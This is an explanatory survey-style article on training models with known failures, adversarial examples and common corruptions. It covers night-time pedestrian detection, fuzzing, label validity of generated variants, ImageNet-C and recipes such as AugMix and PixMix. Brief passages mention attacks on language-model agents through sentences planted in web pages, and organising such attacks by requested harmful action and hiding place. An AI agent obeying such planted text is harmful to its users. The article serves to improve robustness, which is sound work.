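# Training on Known Failures and Attacks: Robustness Gained, Costs Paid, and When to Add Failure Detection

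## What it means to train on known failures

Training on known failures is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable. Developers collect inputs the model has gotten wrong, or generate inputs meant to make it fail, pair each with the correct answer, and train the model on them together with its ordinary data. They use the method for image classifiers, controllers that steer a vehicle from camera images, and language-model agents, which read text and act through software tools.

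Pedestrian detection at night is a typical case. Cars that brake automatically for people in the road depend on software that finds pedestrians in camera images. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector trained only on daytime street scenes. It missed 14% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. (All miss rates here are averages over nine sensitivity settings, from one false detection per hundred images to one per image.) After further training on 4,000 labelled night images, it missed 14% at night. A second detector, of a different design, missed 15% by day and 19% at night, and the same further training reduced its night miss rate to 16%.

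Those totals need careful interpretation. Among pedestrians who were reasonably large and visible, the first detector missed 4% by day and 11% by night. Retraining lowered the night figure to 7%. George and colleagues tested the retrained detectors only on night images, so their results don't show whether the gain at night made detection worse by day.

The idea predates deep learning. The tutorial *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting* (2019) credits Matsuoka (1992) with adding noise to a network's training inputs. In 1995, Bishop proved that for small noise this amounts to training on clean inputs with a penalty on outputs that change quickly as the input changes, as *Quantum machine learning* (2017) recounts. In 2013 and 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make an accurate classifier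 fail, and researchers soon began to train on such images too.

### Shifts, corruptions, attacks and their variants

*Nominal inputs* are the ordinary inputs a system is built for, and *nominal accuracy*, which many papers call "clean accuracy", is its accuracy on them. For the pedestrian detector, the nominal inputs were street scenes in daylight. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those it learned from, and the change from day to night is a large one. George and colleagues measured it by passing images through a detection network and calculating how far one set of feature vectors would have to move to coincide with another. Day and night images were 34.8 apart on this scale, while two separate sets of night images were 5.6 apart.

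A *corruption* is an unplanned degradation of an input, such as sensor noise in low light, blur from a moving camera, fog or JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test set that covers 15 types of corruption, including these four, at five severities each.

An *adversarial attack* is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model fail. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the textbook example, a photograph of a panda. The attacker computes, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the model's error, and shifts the pixel by a tiny fixed amount in that direction. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier now answers "gibbon". The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may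 make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for one of its main tests on small colour images, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Against a language-model agent, the attack might be a sentence planted in a web page that the agent will read.

A *mutation* is a variant of a known failure or attack that an automatic edit or search produces. *2PCNet* (2023) describes a simple way to make night-like variants of daytime street images. Software darkens the image, lowers its contrast and adds glare, applying each edit with a set probability and at random strength. One photograph can yield many variants, and the daytime labels still apply because the pedestrians stay in the same place. *Data augmentation* means adding altered copies of training examples, with correct labels, to the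 training data. The labels need to stay correct. George and colleagues also tried turning day into night with a general-purpose image editor, but it introduced artefacts and did not preserve pedestrians consistently. Training on its output raised the detector's night miss rate from 20% to 37%.

A *failure family* is a group of failures that share one cause, however different they look. Sorting failures by when they happened can put them in the wrong families. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a simulated Cessna that a neural network steers along a runway using a camera on the wing. They worked out which starting positions and headings would eventually lead the aircraft off the runway at several times of day. At night, it ran off from some positions because the centreline was too dark for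 the network to locate. In the morning, it ran off from other positions because the network mistook a brightly lit marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. From one of those morning positions, the aircraft taxied safely at night because the marking was too dim to register. At every time of day, it failed when it started too close to the edge for any steering command to bring it back in time. Adding only dark images to the training data would address only the first of these causes.

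### Average case and worst case

Fog and an attacker's perturbation can both turn a right answer into a wrong one, but they call for different measurements because only the attacker searches for the model's weak spot. For corruptions such as fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as the model's average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. For attacks, Croce and colleagues define *robust accuracy* as the share of inputs on which the model answers correctly under every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make.

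A model's accuracy can be very different under random alterations and under attack. Suppose that each of a hundred images has a thousand possible small alterations, and that the model fails on exactly one alteration of each image. The model is right 99.9% of the time when alterations are chosen at random, but never when an attacker picks the one that fails.

The difference also affects how far one can trust a test. A sample of corrupted images gives a fair estimate of average accuracy. Measuring worst-case accuracy requires finding the worst inputs, and an exact search is infeasible for all but small networks, so testers run the strongest attacks they have. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures.

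Researchers disagree about how much robustness to attacks and robustness to everyday changes in the input carry over to each other. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded from their experiments that the two are independent. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that one defence against attacks made classifiers noticeably steadier under everyday changes, such as small shifts and changes of brightness, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer who needs both kinds of robustness has to measure both.

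### The training objective

Training works on a *loss*, a number that grows with the model's error on an example, and adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss small. With a nominal set and a failure set, both correctly labelled, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − w) × loss on nominal data + w × loss on failure data

where each loss is an average over its set, and w, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much the failures count. At w = 0 the model learns from ordinary data alone, and at w = 1 from failures alone.

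Developers often set w without writing it down, simply by pooling the two sets. If the pool holds 95,000 nominal images and 5,000 failures, w is 0.05. If every failure image goes in five times, the pool holds 25,000 failure images out of 120,000 and w rises to about 0.21. Chakraborty and colleagues had to do something of this kind with their aircraft controller. They repeated the failure images until these were numerous enough to steer the retraining, and kept enough ordinary images in the pool for the network not to lose what it had already learned. (*Adversarial training* uses no fixed failure set. It generates fresh attacks against the current model as training proceeds, so that the weights minimise a loss which the attacks maximise.)

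An experiment by Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, shows what w does. They trained the same pedestrian detector on day images, on night images and on a mixture, cutting down the larger sets so that the amount of training data was comparable. The miss rates, for reasonably large and visible pedestrians, were:

| Training images | Missed by day | Missed by night |
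|---|---|---|
| Day only (w = 0) | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Day and night | 14.6% | 23.1% |
| Night only (w = 1) | 21.3% | 18.6% |

The detector is old and the training sets were small, so the miss rates are high by current standards, but the pattern is still useful. Mixing in night images lowered the night miss rate by ten points and raised the day miss rate by a tenth of a point. Compared with this mixed training, using night images alone lowered the night miss rate by another 4.5 points but raised the day miss rate by 6.7. By a rough measure that weights each detector's day and night miss rates by their share of driving, the mixed detector beats the day-only one once night makes up more than about 1% of driving, and the night-only detector beats the mixed one only above about 60%.

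The objective has only two terms, one for nominal data and one for failure data. Training therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the model's output on inputs unlike either set. Laugros and colleagues found that training on carefully selected corruptions made networks more robust to corruptions that were not in their training data. But Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 work by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs.

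Both outcomes occurred in the aircraft experiment. Chakraborty and colleagues took all their failure images from a single runway, in the morning and at night under clear skies. After retraining, the set of starting positions and conditions that led the aircraft off the runway was 20% smaller. The network's average error also fell by 10% on a runway at another airport. But from some starting positions there, the retrained controller did worse than the original, and the aircraft ran off the runway where another runway merged from the right, a layout absent from the failure images.

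### What it costs

The first drawback is extra computation. Adding examples lengthens training, and generated attacks take much more computation than stored images because the training program must compute the model's gradients at least one extra time for each attack before using it to update the weights. Zhao and colleagues list time efficiency among the main unsolved problems of adversarial training.

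The second is performance on nominal inputs. The bottom row of the table shows an extreme loss, with the day miss rate up by almost half. An improved average can hide smaller losses, as it did when the retrained aircraft performed worse from some starting positions. A developer who tests only on the failures will not notice these losses.

The third is the work of finding and labelling failures, which can take more effort than the training itself. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that simulating a million aircraft taxi runs one by one, at six seconds each, would take about 70 days. Their own method, which calculates the unsafe starting positions without simulating every run, took about 15 hours. They didn't need to label anything, because the simulator records exactly where the aircraft is. Street photographs have no such record, so people drew the boxes around the more than 238,000 persons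 in the EuroCity Persons images. The night portion of that collection is only a fifth the size of the day portion, so labels are scarcer for the night images, where the day-trained detector fails.

### Detectors, fallbacks and alerts

Retraining happens before release and addresses failures that have already been found. A *failure detector* runs beside the model during use and flags inputs on which the model is likely to fail. On the simulated aircraft, the detector is a second network that classifies each camera image as safe or as likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. The system also needs a *fallback*, a safer behaviour to switch to when an input is flagged. In one version, the aircraft slows a little with each flagged image until it obtains a safe image or stops. An operator alert brings in a person who, if the alert arrives in time, may be able to resolve a situation that the fallback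 can only keep from getting worse.

A detector's *recall* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag tends to raise both, so catching more failures usually means more unnecessary stops for the aircraft.

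## Collecting failures and generating variants of them

A team that wants to train on failures must first collect them. For software that reads road signs, they might come from incident reports, test drives on which the software and the driver disagreed, simulator runs that ended badly, and automatic search. The team sorts the failures into families by cause, generates variants of each one, and checks that every variant still has the right label. Then it deletes near-copies and sets aside a few whole families to test the model on causes absent from its training data. Each stored image needs a record of its family, its original and the edit that produced it, because the later steps rely on it.

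### Finding failures and their causes

Logs contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and rare ones may be missing. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car's braking controller for 15,000 episodes and then looked for starting conditions from which it still failed. They varied the car's speed and the position, size and slipperiness of a patch on the road. Random search needed 30,298 episodes on average to find a failure. Seven of ten searches found none in their first 15,000 episodes, so a tester who stopped there might have called the controller safe.

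The researchers then fitted a probability model to the starting conditions of the failures during training and drew new test conditions from it. This search found a failure every 6 episodes on average. Because it searches near earlier failures, it tends to find more members of known families and can miss a family that never came up in training. A team that uses it should also run some random search or, where a simulator allows it, calculate the unsafe starting positions directly, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for their taxiing aircraft.

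To find a failure's cause, the team can change one suspected factor and run the model again. Suppose the model misreads a muddy sign at dusk. If brightening the image doesn't fix the error, darkness alone doesn't explain it. If removing the mud does, the image belongs in the family of failures caused by mud. Changing only one factor is easy in a simulator, but edits to photographs only approximate it.

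Sorting thousands of failures requires some automation. *DeepRepair* (2020) clusters the failure images and copies their visual style onto labeled training images. Across fifteen kinds of degradation, it improved accuracy on corrupted images more than four augmentation methods and two other repair methods did, and it also improved accuracy on clean images. It suits failures caused by how an image looks, such as those from a dirty lens. It would probably not have helped the aircraft that ran off where a second runway merged, because copying an image's style does not reproduce the runway layout. Someone still has to check that the failures in a cluster have the same cause.

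### Making variants

The simplest method is a parameter sweep, which applies one edit at a series of strengths. *DeepTest* (2017), a tool for testing networks that steer cars from camera images, applied seven edits at ten settings each to 1,000 road images, producing 70,000 variants. Rotation, for example, ran from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. A sweep also locates the strength at which a model starts to fail. If a sign reader works in fog up to 40% density and people can read the sign up to 70%, the most useful variants lie between 40% and 70%.

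A variant is useful only if someone knows the right answer to it. Software testers handle this with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the method to image search. If an edit leaves the meaning of a query image unchanged, the top results should still belong to the same category, and nobody has to label anything. For a steering network, adding fog to an image should not change the steering angle.

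In practice the relation needs some tolerance, because a car can safely steer a little more or less. DeepTest flags a variant when the network's squared error on it exceeds a multiple λ of its average squared error on the unaltered images. Across three networks, DeepTest flagged 9,018 failures in fog at λ = 1 but 2,801 at λ = 10. At λ = 5, it flagged 6,339 failures of all kinds, and its developers judged by eye that the steering was safe in 130 of them.

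The survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that filters imitating fog and rain, like DeepTest's, cannot simulate complex weather. It also describes a rival tool, DeepRoad, which makes rainy and snowy scenes with a generative network.

Unlike a sweep, *fuzzing* alters images at random. The fuzzer picks an image that the model classifies correctly, alters it and runs the model on the result. If the model misclassifies the altered image, the fuzzer stores it as a failure. If the model classifies it correctly but the image triggers new behaviour inside the network, the fuzzer queues it for further alteration. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it. Measures of new behaviour are called *coverage*, and the oldest counts the network's units that have responded strongly to at least one input.

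*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures on four image collections. The measures led to similar failures and similar gains from retraining, but a run took about two hours with the fastest and more than two days with the slowest. The choice of which image to alter next mattered much more than the choice of measure. TensorFuzz, a well-known fuzzer, favours recently altered images and drew its failures from only 7% of the available originals. Capping alterations at 100 per original raised that share to 78%. *DeepHunter* (2019) had already reported that choosing images for diversity exposes more defects than choosing recent ones.

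A fuzzer can also use the model's loss to choose variants. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes Sensei, a tool that represents each variant as a sequence of edits, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15". A genetic algorithm changes one setting in a sequence, or joins the first part of one sequence to the last part of another, and keeps the sequences that produce the highest loss. Sensei always applies the sequence to the original image, so that edits don't accumulate until the image is unrecognisable.

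A search that rewards only high loss can end up with many versions of the same heavy blur. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, avoids this by sorting variants into a grid. With five levels of darkness on one axis and five levels of blur on the other, the grid has 25 cells. The algorithm compares variants only within a cell and keeps the one on which the model does worst. This gives up to 25 different failures, including mild ones that a plain search would have dropped. For a language-model agent, the axes could be the harmful action that an attack requests and the place where its text is hidden. The quality of the results depends on the axes, which a person has to choose. Adding more variants does not make up for poorly chosen axes, and for agents a larger collection of attacks can even give a weaker defence.

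### When a variant changes the right answer

A handwritten 6 rotated by 15 degrees is still a 6, but at 90 degrees people hesitate over what it is, and at 180 degrees it is a 9. A generator that copies the original's label onto every variant will label that 9 as a 6, and training on it teaches the model an error.

The harm depends on how many such images there are. Suppose the training data has 6,000 ordinary nines, and the generator adds 2,000 upside-down sixes still labelled 6. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by matching the label proportions, giving a probability of 75% to "9" and 25% to "6". It still reads nines correctly, but with less confidence. If the team then uses each upside-down six four times to give failures more weight, there are 8,000 look-alikes labelled 6 and only 6,000 nines, so the network minimises its loss by favouring "6" even for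 an ordinary 9. In real handwriting the two groups differ a little, so the damage would be smaller.

Fuzzing makes the problem worse because it selects for wrong labels. If the correct label changes for 2% of 10,000 variants and the model classifies those 200 correctly, the fuzzer records 200 false failures because it still uses the old labels. If the model gets 5% of the other 9,800 wrong, that adds 490 real failures. The fuzzer then stores 690 images, and 29% of them have the wrong label, compared with 2% of all the variants. This share grows as the model improves.

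Human checks have found similar or higher error rates. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors reviewed 25 generated digits that had changed a classifier's answer and accepted only 11 as valid examples of the intended class. When the researchers restricted how far the generator could stray from typical digits, the share accepted rose to 80% at the best setting. The sample is tiny, but even at 80%, one image in five would train the model on a wrong label or add nothing useful.

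Blur can make a 30 km/h sign impossible to tell from an 80. The blurred image then has no right answer, and a network trained on it with the label "30" learns to predict 30 when the number is unreadable. Such an image should be removed from the network's training set. It can still be useful for training a failure detector, because "unreadable" is a correct label for it.

The first safeguard is a limit on each edit. Gao and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, shifts of up to 10% of the image's size, and brightness changes of up to 32 steps on a scale of 255. They made no colour edits to a set of face photographs, because faces are very sensitive to them. The right limit depends on the task. A 30-degree rotation is acceptable for a digit, but *DeepTest* singled it out as too large for a road scene, because tilting the road can change the correct steering angle. *CAGFuzz*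 (2019) instead limits how much an image's deep features change, so it needs no separate limit for each edit. This relies on a network to measure similarity, and that measure may be unreliable on the same images the model gets wrong.

Automatic checkers catch only some of the unusable variants that generators produce. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five generators on three classification tasks and asked 220 people to judge the images. They also tested two automatic validators, which learn to reconstruct the training images and reject new images they reconstruct badly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched the human judgments 78% of the time. But accepted images did not always keep their original labels. For example, an upside-down 6 is a valid digit and looks like the training data, but it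 is now a 9.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses human assessors instead of automatic validators for this reason. Two assessors saw each image and either chose one of the possible classes or marked it invalid. Asking "which digit is this?" is better than asking "is this a valid 6?", since the second question suggests the answer. Checking every image this way takes a lot of work, so a team can check a random sample from each edit at each strength and discard the settings where people often disagree with the label.

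A related test shows whether the model uses the right evidence. For questions about pictures, *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) pairs harmless edits, such as masking the background, with a control that removes the part of the picture that holds the answer. Removing that part should lower the model's support for the correct answer. If a model that reads speed-limit signs still answers "30" after the sign is painted over, it is relying on something else, perhaps the type of road, and training on more images of foggy signs won't correct that.

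### Removing near-copies

Most fuzzers can produce thousands of failures, but the count means little because, as *DeepXplore* (2017) warns, tiny changes to one failing image can yield any number of failures with the same root cause. When the tool searched for new coverage as well as failures, it found fewer failures (776 instead of 871 in one run), but they differed more from the original inputs.

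A team can remove near-copies by measuring the distance between images, preferably in a network's feature space, and keeping one from each tight group. It can also cap the number of variants per original. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on failures that TensorFuzz produced without such a cap, nominal accuracy fell by 21 points on average, and by 43 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With a cap of 100 alterations per original, the average change was close to zero. They attribute the drop to the networks overfitting to a few heavily altered originals.

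Near-copies also make tests less reliable. If a team randomly splits its variants into training and test sets, variants of the same photograph end up in both, and the test partly measures whether the network has memorized that photograph. All variants from the same family, or at least from the same original, have to go in the same set.

### What retraining on generated failures gained

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree. Its developers added 100 such images to 60,000 handwritten digits and trained three small networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 1–3% more than with 100 randomly chosen images or 100 adversarial ones. A majority vote among the networks supplied the labels. This avoids labeling by hand, but networks trained on the same data often share mistakes, and when most of them make the same one,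 the image gets the wrong label.

DeepTest added synthetic fog and rain to the images from one recording, then retrained a steering network on two thirds of the altered images together with its original data. On the remaining third, the network's mean squared error (with steering angles scaled to run from −1 to 1) fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On unaltered images it fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The split was random, so near-identical frames may have been in both the training and test images. The same filters also made the training fog and the test fog, so the network learned to handle the filter, and nobody tested it in real fog.

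Sensei's evaluation was much larger, with 15 networks on five image collections. Gao and colleagues counted a test image as correct only if the network got it right under every combination of edits they tried, which makes the measure a version of robust accuracy for everyday changes. The averages were:

| Training data | Correct under three kinds of edit | Correct under six kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
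| Original images only | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random variant of each image | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| The worst of ten random variants | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Variants found by Sensei's genetic search | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement came from random variants, which take almost no extra compute. Searching for variants the network handles badly added another 14 points with three kinds of edit and 22 points with six, where there are more possible variants that could fail. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, a smaller industrial study, also found that genetic search beat two random methods, but the developers interviewed for it wanted augmentation that didn't slow training down. A version of Sensei that skips images the network already handles well cut training time by 25% on average and lowered robust accuracy by about one point.

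Gao and colleagues also compared Sensei, which searches for new variants on every pass through the data, with the more usual method of finding bad variants for a finished network and retraining on that fixed set. Sensei's robust accuracy was 10 to 27 points higher, depending on the dataset. A fixed set goes out of date as the network changes, so a team should search again after retraining. The comparison somewhat favours Sensei because the other networks had only five extra passes to learn from their failures.

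More recently, a fuzzer by Vekariya and colleagues generated about 1.5 million failures by adding fog, rain, blur and lighting changes to handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-100 photographs. After the networks were retrained on failures from one run, their average accuracy on failures from other runs rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while their nominal accuracy fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

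The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the fuzzer chose images that networks had misclassified, which guaranteed a starting accuracy near zero. The runs also began from the same originals, so a "new" failure could be another version of a photograph that the network had already trained on. The second figure probably looks better than it should, because the originals came from the same test set that the researchers used to measure nominal accuracy. Even so, accuracy on ordinary traffic signs fell by at least 2 points from 99.69%, which raised errors from about 3 signs in 1,000 to at least 23.

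Other researchers have changed what the search looks for. *RobOT* ranks test cases by how much each is likely to matter for robustness to adversarial attacks, and reports 51% more improvement in robustness on average than DeepGini, an earlier method for prioritising tests.

### Choosing the share of failure data

The frequency of failures in real use is a poor guide to their weight w in the training loss. A braking failure that occurs once in 30,000 episodes would hardly influence training if weighted by its frequency, however serious it is. The usual method is to train several copies of the model with different weights, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and compare their nominal accuracy and their accuracy on failures kept out of training.

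The comparison has to account for how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose one input in 1,000 belongs to a failure family, and that raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts errors on those inputs from 40% to 25% but raises nominal errors from 1.0% to 1.1%. Over a million inputs, the higher w prevents 150 errors on the failure family and adds about 1,000 elsewhere. The change is worthwhile only if an error on the failure family does at least seven times as much harm as an ordinary one, which may well be true for a missed stop sign but probably isn't for a mistake in a photo-sorting app.

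High values of w do less harm when the variants stay close to the ordinary images. From the second pass onward, Sensei replaces every training image with a variant, so w is effectively 1, but nominal accuracy still rose on four of the five collections. On the fifth, small pictures of clothing, it fell by about 3 points. The pedestrian detector trained only on night images did worse by day because those images looked nothing like a daytime street.

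A single w also hides the differences between families. A pool might contain 95,000 ordinary sign images and 5,000 failures: 4,800 in fog, 150 in low sun and 50 of signs half covered by branches. Covered signs make up 0.05% of the pool, so with 128 images per training step, one appears about every 16 steps. Fog dominates what the network learns from failures, and the network may keep failing on covered signs while the average over all failures looks good.

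The remedy is to *upsample* the rare families, which means drawing from them more often than their size would dictate. If every family had an equal share and w = 0.2, the network would see each covered sign about 133 times for every 100,000 images, and could memorise all 50. A common compromise is to make each family's share proportional to the square root of its size, which reduces this to about 32 times. Generating 30 variants of each covered sign would then provide 1,500 different images, and the network would see each about once. Someone should first check the labels of the 50 originals by hand, because any mistake would be repeated in all 30 variants.

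## Training on common corruptions

The searches described so far look for the failures of one model. Noise, blur, fog and compression reduce the accuracy of almost every image classifier, so researchers have developed general training methods for them, along with standard tests that a team can use without collecting its own failures.

### The ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C tests

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are software imitations, which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to ImageNet's validation images:

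- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

The 15 corruptions, each applied at five severities, produce 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, the ten-class companion of CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions, because the score would overstate robustness to new ones. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

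Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual score compares a model with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each corruption c,

CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates on c at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates on c at the same severities)

If a model's five error rates in fog add up to 180% and AlexNet's add up to 270%, the model's fog score is 180/270, or 67%. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 scores. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scores 57% on changed brightness and 89% on frosted-glass blur, and has an mCE of 76.7%.

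A model can have a low mCE just because it makes fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105, so corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, even though it makes fewer errors overall. Some papers also use "mCE" for a plain average of error rates, not scaled by AlexNet's, and those figures cannot be compared with the scaled ones.

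### Adding noise directly

The simplest recipe adds a random number to each colour value of a training image, clips the result to the valid range and keeps the label. Each pass through the data uses new noise, so the network never trains on the same noisy image twice. Noise over the whole image can lower accuracy on uncorrupted images, so a common remedy is to add it only to a random patch.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, measured what patched noise adds to a network already trained with Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each image. They left out every type of noise that the test contains. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 72.9% to 85.0%, while nominal accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the corrupted accuracy rose by 13.6 points and nominal accuracy fell by 1.3. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of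 small pictures in 200 classes, noise gained just 1.2 points on corrupted images and cost 0.7 on ordinary ones. (For each method, they report the best of three runs, so all their figures are slightly flattering.)

Training on noise can also make a network underfit, meaning it no longer learns even its training data well. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 work by Zheng and colleagues, who addressed this problem by training the network to give the same output for a noisy image as for the clean one. AugMix, a 2019 method, uses a similar idea.

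### AugMix and its consistency loss

AugMix prepares each training image as follows:

1. Put three copies of the image through separate chains of one to three random edits, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of tones.
2. Average the three results, using random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered image.
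5. Run the network on the original and on both altered images.

Blending with the original keeps the result recognisable even when several strong edits occur together.

The loss has two parts, which Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write out as

loss = (error on the original image) + λ × JSD

where λ sets the weight of the second part. JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the network's three predictions disagree. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered images, and M is their average, then

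JSD = ⅓ [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

KL(p‖M) is the sum, over all classes, of p × log(p/M). It is zero when p and M are identical.

Suppose the original image shows a 30 km/h sign, and the network assigns a probability of 90% to "30" and 10% to "80". For the two altered images, it assigns 60% and 30% to "30". The average probability of "30" is then 60%, and the JSD is about 0.14. If the three probabilities were 90%, 85% and 80%, the JSD would be about 0.007. Training penalizes a higher JSD, so it pushes the network to make similar predictions for all three images.

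Only the first part of the loss uses the label. An altered image that no longer matches its label can still do harm, because the second part pulls the prediction for the clean image towards the prediction for the altered one.

The consistency loss takes a lot of compute because the network has to process three images for every one in the training set. Siedel and colleagues timed NoisyMix, a recipe that combines AugMix with noise and uses this loss. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 38 seconds, compared with 18 for ordinary training, and one pass through Tiny ImageNet took 89 seconds instead of 33. When they added the loss to their own recipe, described below, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet. A team with limited compute should first try its altered images as ordinary labelled examples and add the consistency loss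 only if it helps.

### DeepAugment, PixMix and style transfer

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a second neural network trained to output a near copy of its input. It randomly alters the calculations inside this network, so the output images are warped, discoloured or smeared, but they keep their original labels.

PixMix mixes each photograph several times with structurally complex pictures, such as fractals, by adding or multiplying their pixel values. Some of these pictures are "feature visualisations", images generated to excite particular units of a neural network. PixMix uses no second network during training.

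Style transfer gives a photograph the textures and colours of a painting. The version that Siedel and colleagues use has three steps. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into grids of numbers, with one grid, or channel, for each feature that the network detects. In every channel, the software then replaces the photograph's average and spread with those of the painting:

new value = σ(painting) × (value − μ(photo)) / σ(photo) + μ(painting)

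where μ is the channel's average and σ its standard deviation. A decoder network then turns the result back into an image. The software can also mix the new values with the old ones to make the effect weaker.

Training on stylised images is meant to make classifiers rely on shape instead of texture, such as fur. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding stylised images to ResNet-50's ordinary training images lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.3.

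### What the recipes cost on ordinary images

Published results for these recipes usually come from different networks and training schedules. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compares five of them under the same conditions on each dataset. RandAugment, the one not yet described, applies a fixed number of standard edits chosen at random. The table shows plain average accuracy on corrupted images, converted from the paper's error rates.

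| Recipe | ImageNet, nominal | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10, nominal | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.48% | 30.6% | 90.25% | 69.5% |
| AugMix | 69.33% (−0.15) | 30.7% | 95.60% (+5.35) | 84.8% |
| RandAugment | 68.85% (−0.63) | 33.1% | 95.77% (+5.52) | 80.4% |
| PixMix | 66.86% (−2.62) | 38.5% | 95.75% (+5.50) | 89.4% |
| DeepAugment | 65.05% (−4.43) | 43.3% | 80.92% (−9.33) | 68.1% |
| Style augmentation | 54.35% (−15.13) | 24.5% | 90.59% (+0.34) | 69.5% |

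On ImageNet, every recipe lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and the two that helped most on corrupted images also had substantial drawbacks. DeepAugment gained 12.7 points on ImageNet-C and lost 4.4 on ordinary images. If all errors matter equally, DeepAugment and PixMix each do better than ordinary training only when at least a quarter of the images in use are as badly corrupted as those in ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix improved accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images.

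Part of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which a network can easily overfit, so altered copies help much as extra photographs would. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images. Yoo and Yoon also trained a small network on it, ResNet-18, for only 50 passes, which left little spare capacity for distorted images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppress and Diversify* that, with the larger ResNet-50, AugMix raised nominal ImageNet accuracy from 75.7% to 76.2% and lowered the AlexNet-scaled mCE from 76.7 to 72.8. AugMix's small loss in the table may therefore be due more to the network and schedule than to AugMix itself.

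A weak baseline also inflates the gains on CIFAR-10. Yoo and Yoon's ordinary network reached 90.25% nominal accuracy, while the one trained by Siedel and colleagues reached 94.6%. AugMix gained 5.35 points over the weaker network but only 1.2 over the stronger one.

DeepAugment did poorly on CIFAR-10, probably because its distorting networks suit large photographs and CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide. Siedel and colleagues enlarged the images before applying DeepAugment, and a network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment then reached 95.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 88.7% on corrupted ones.

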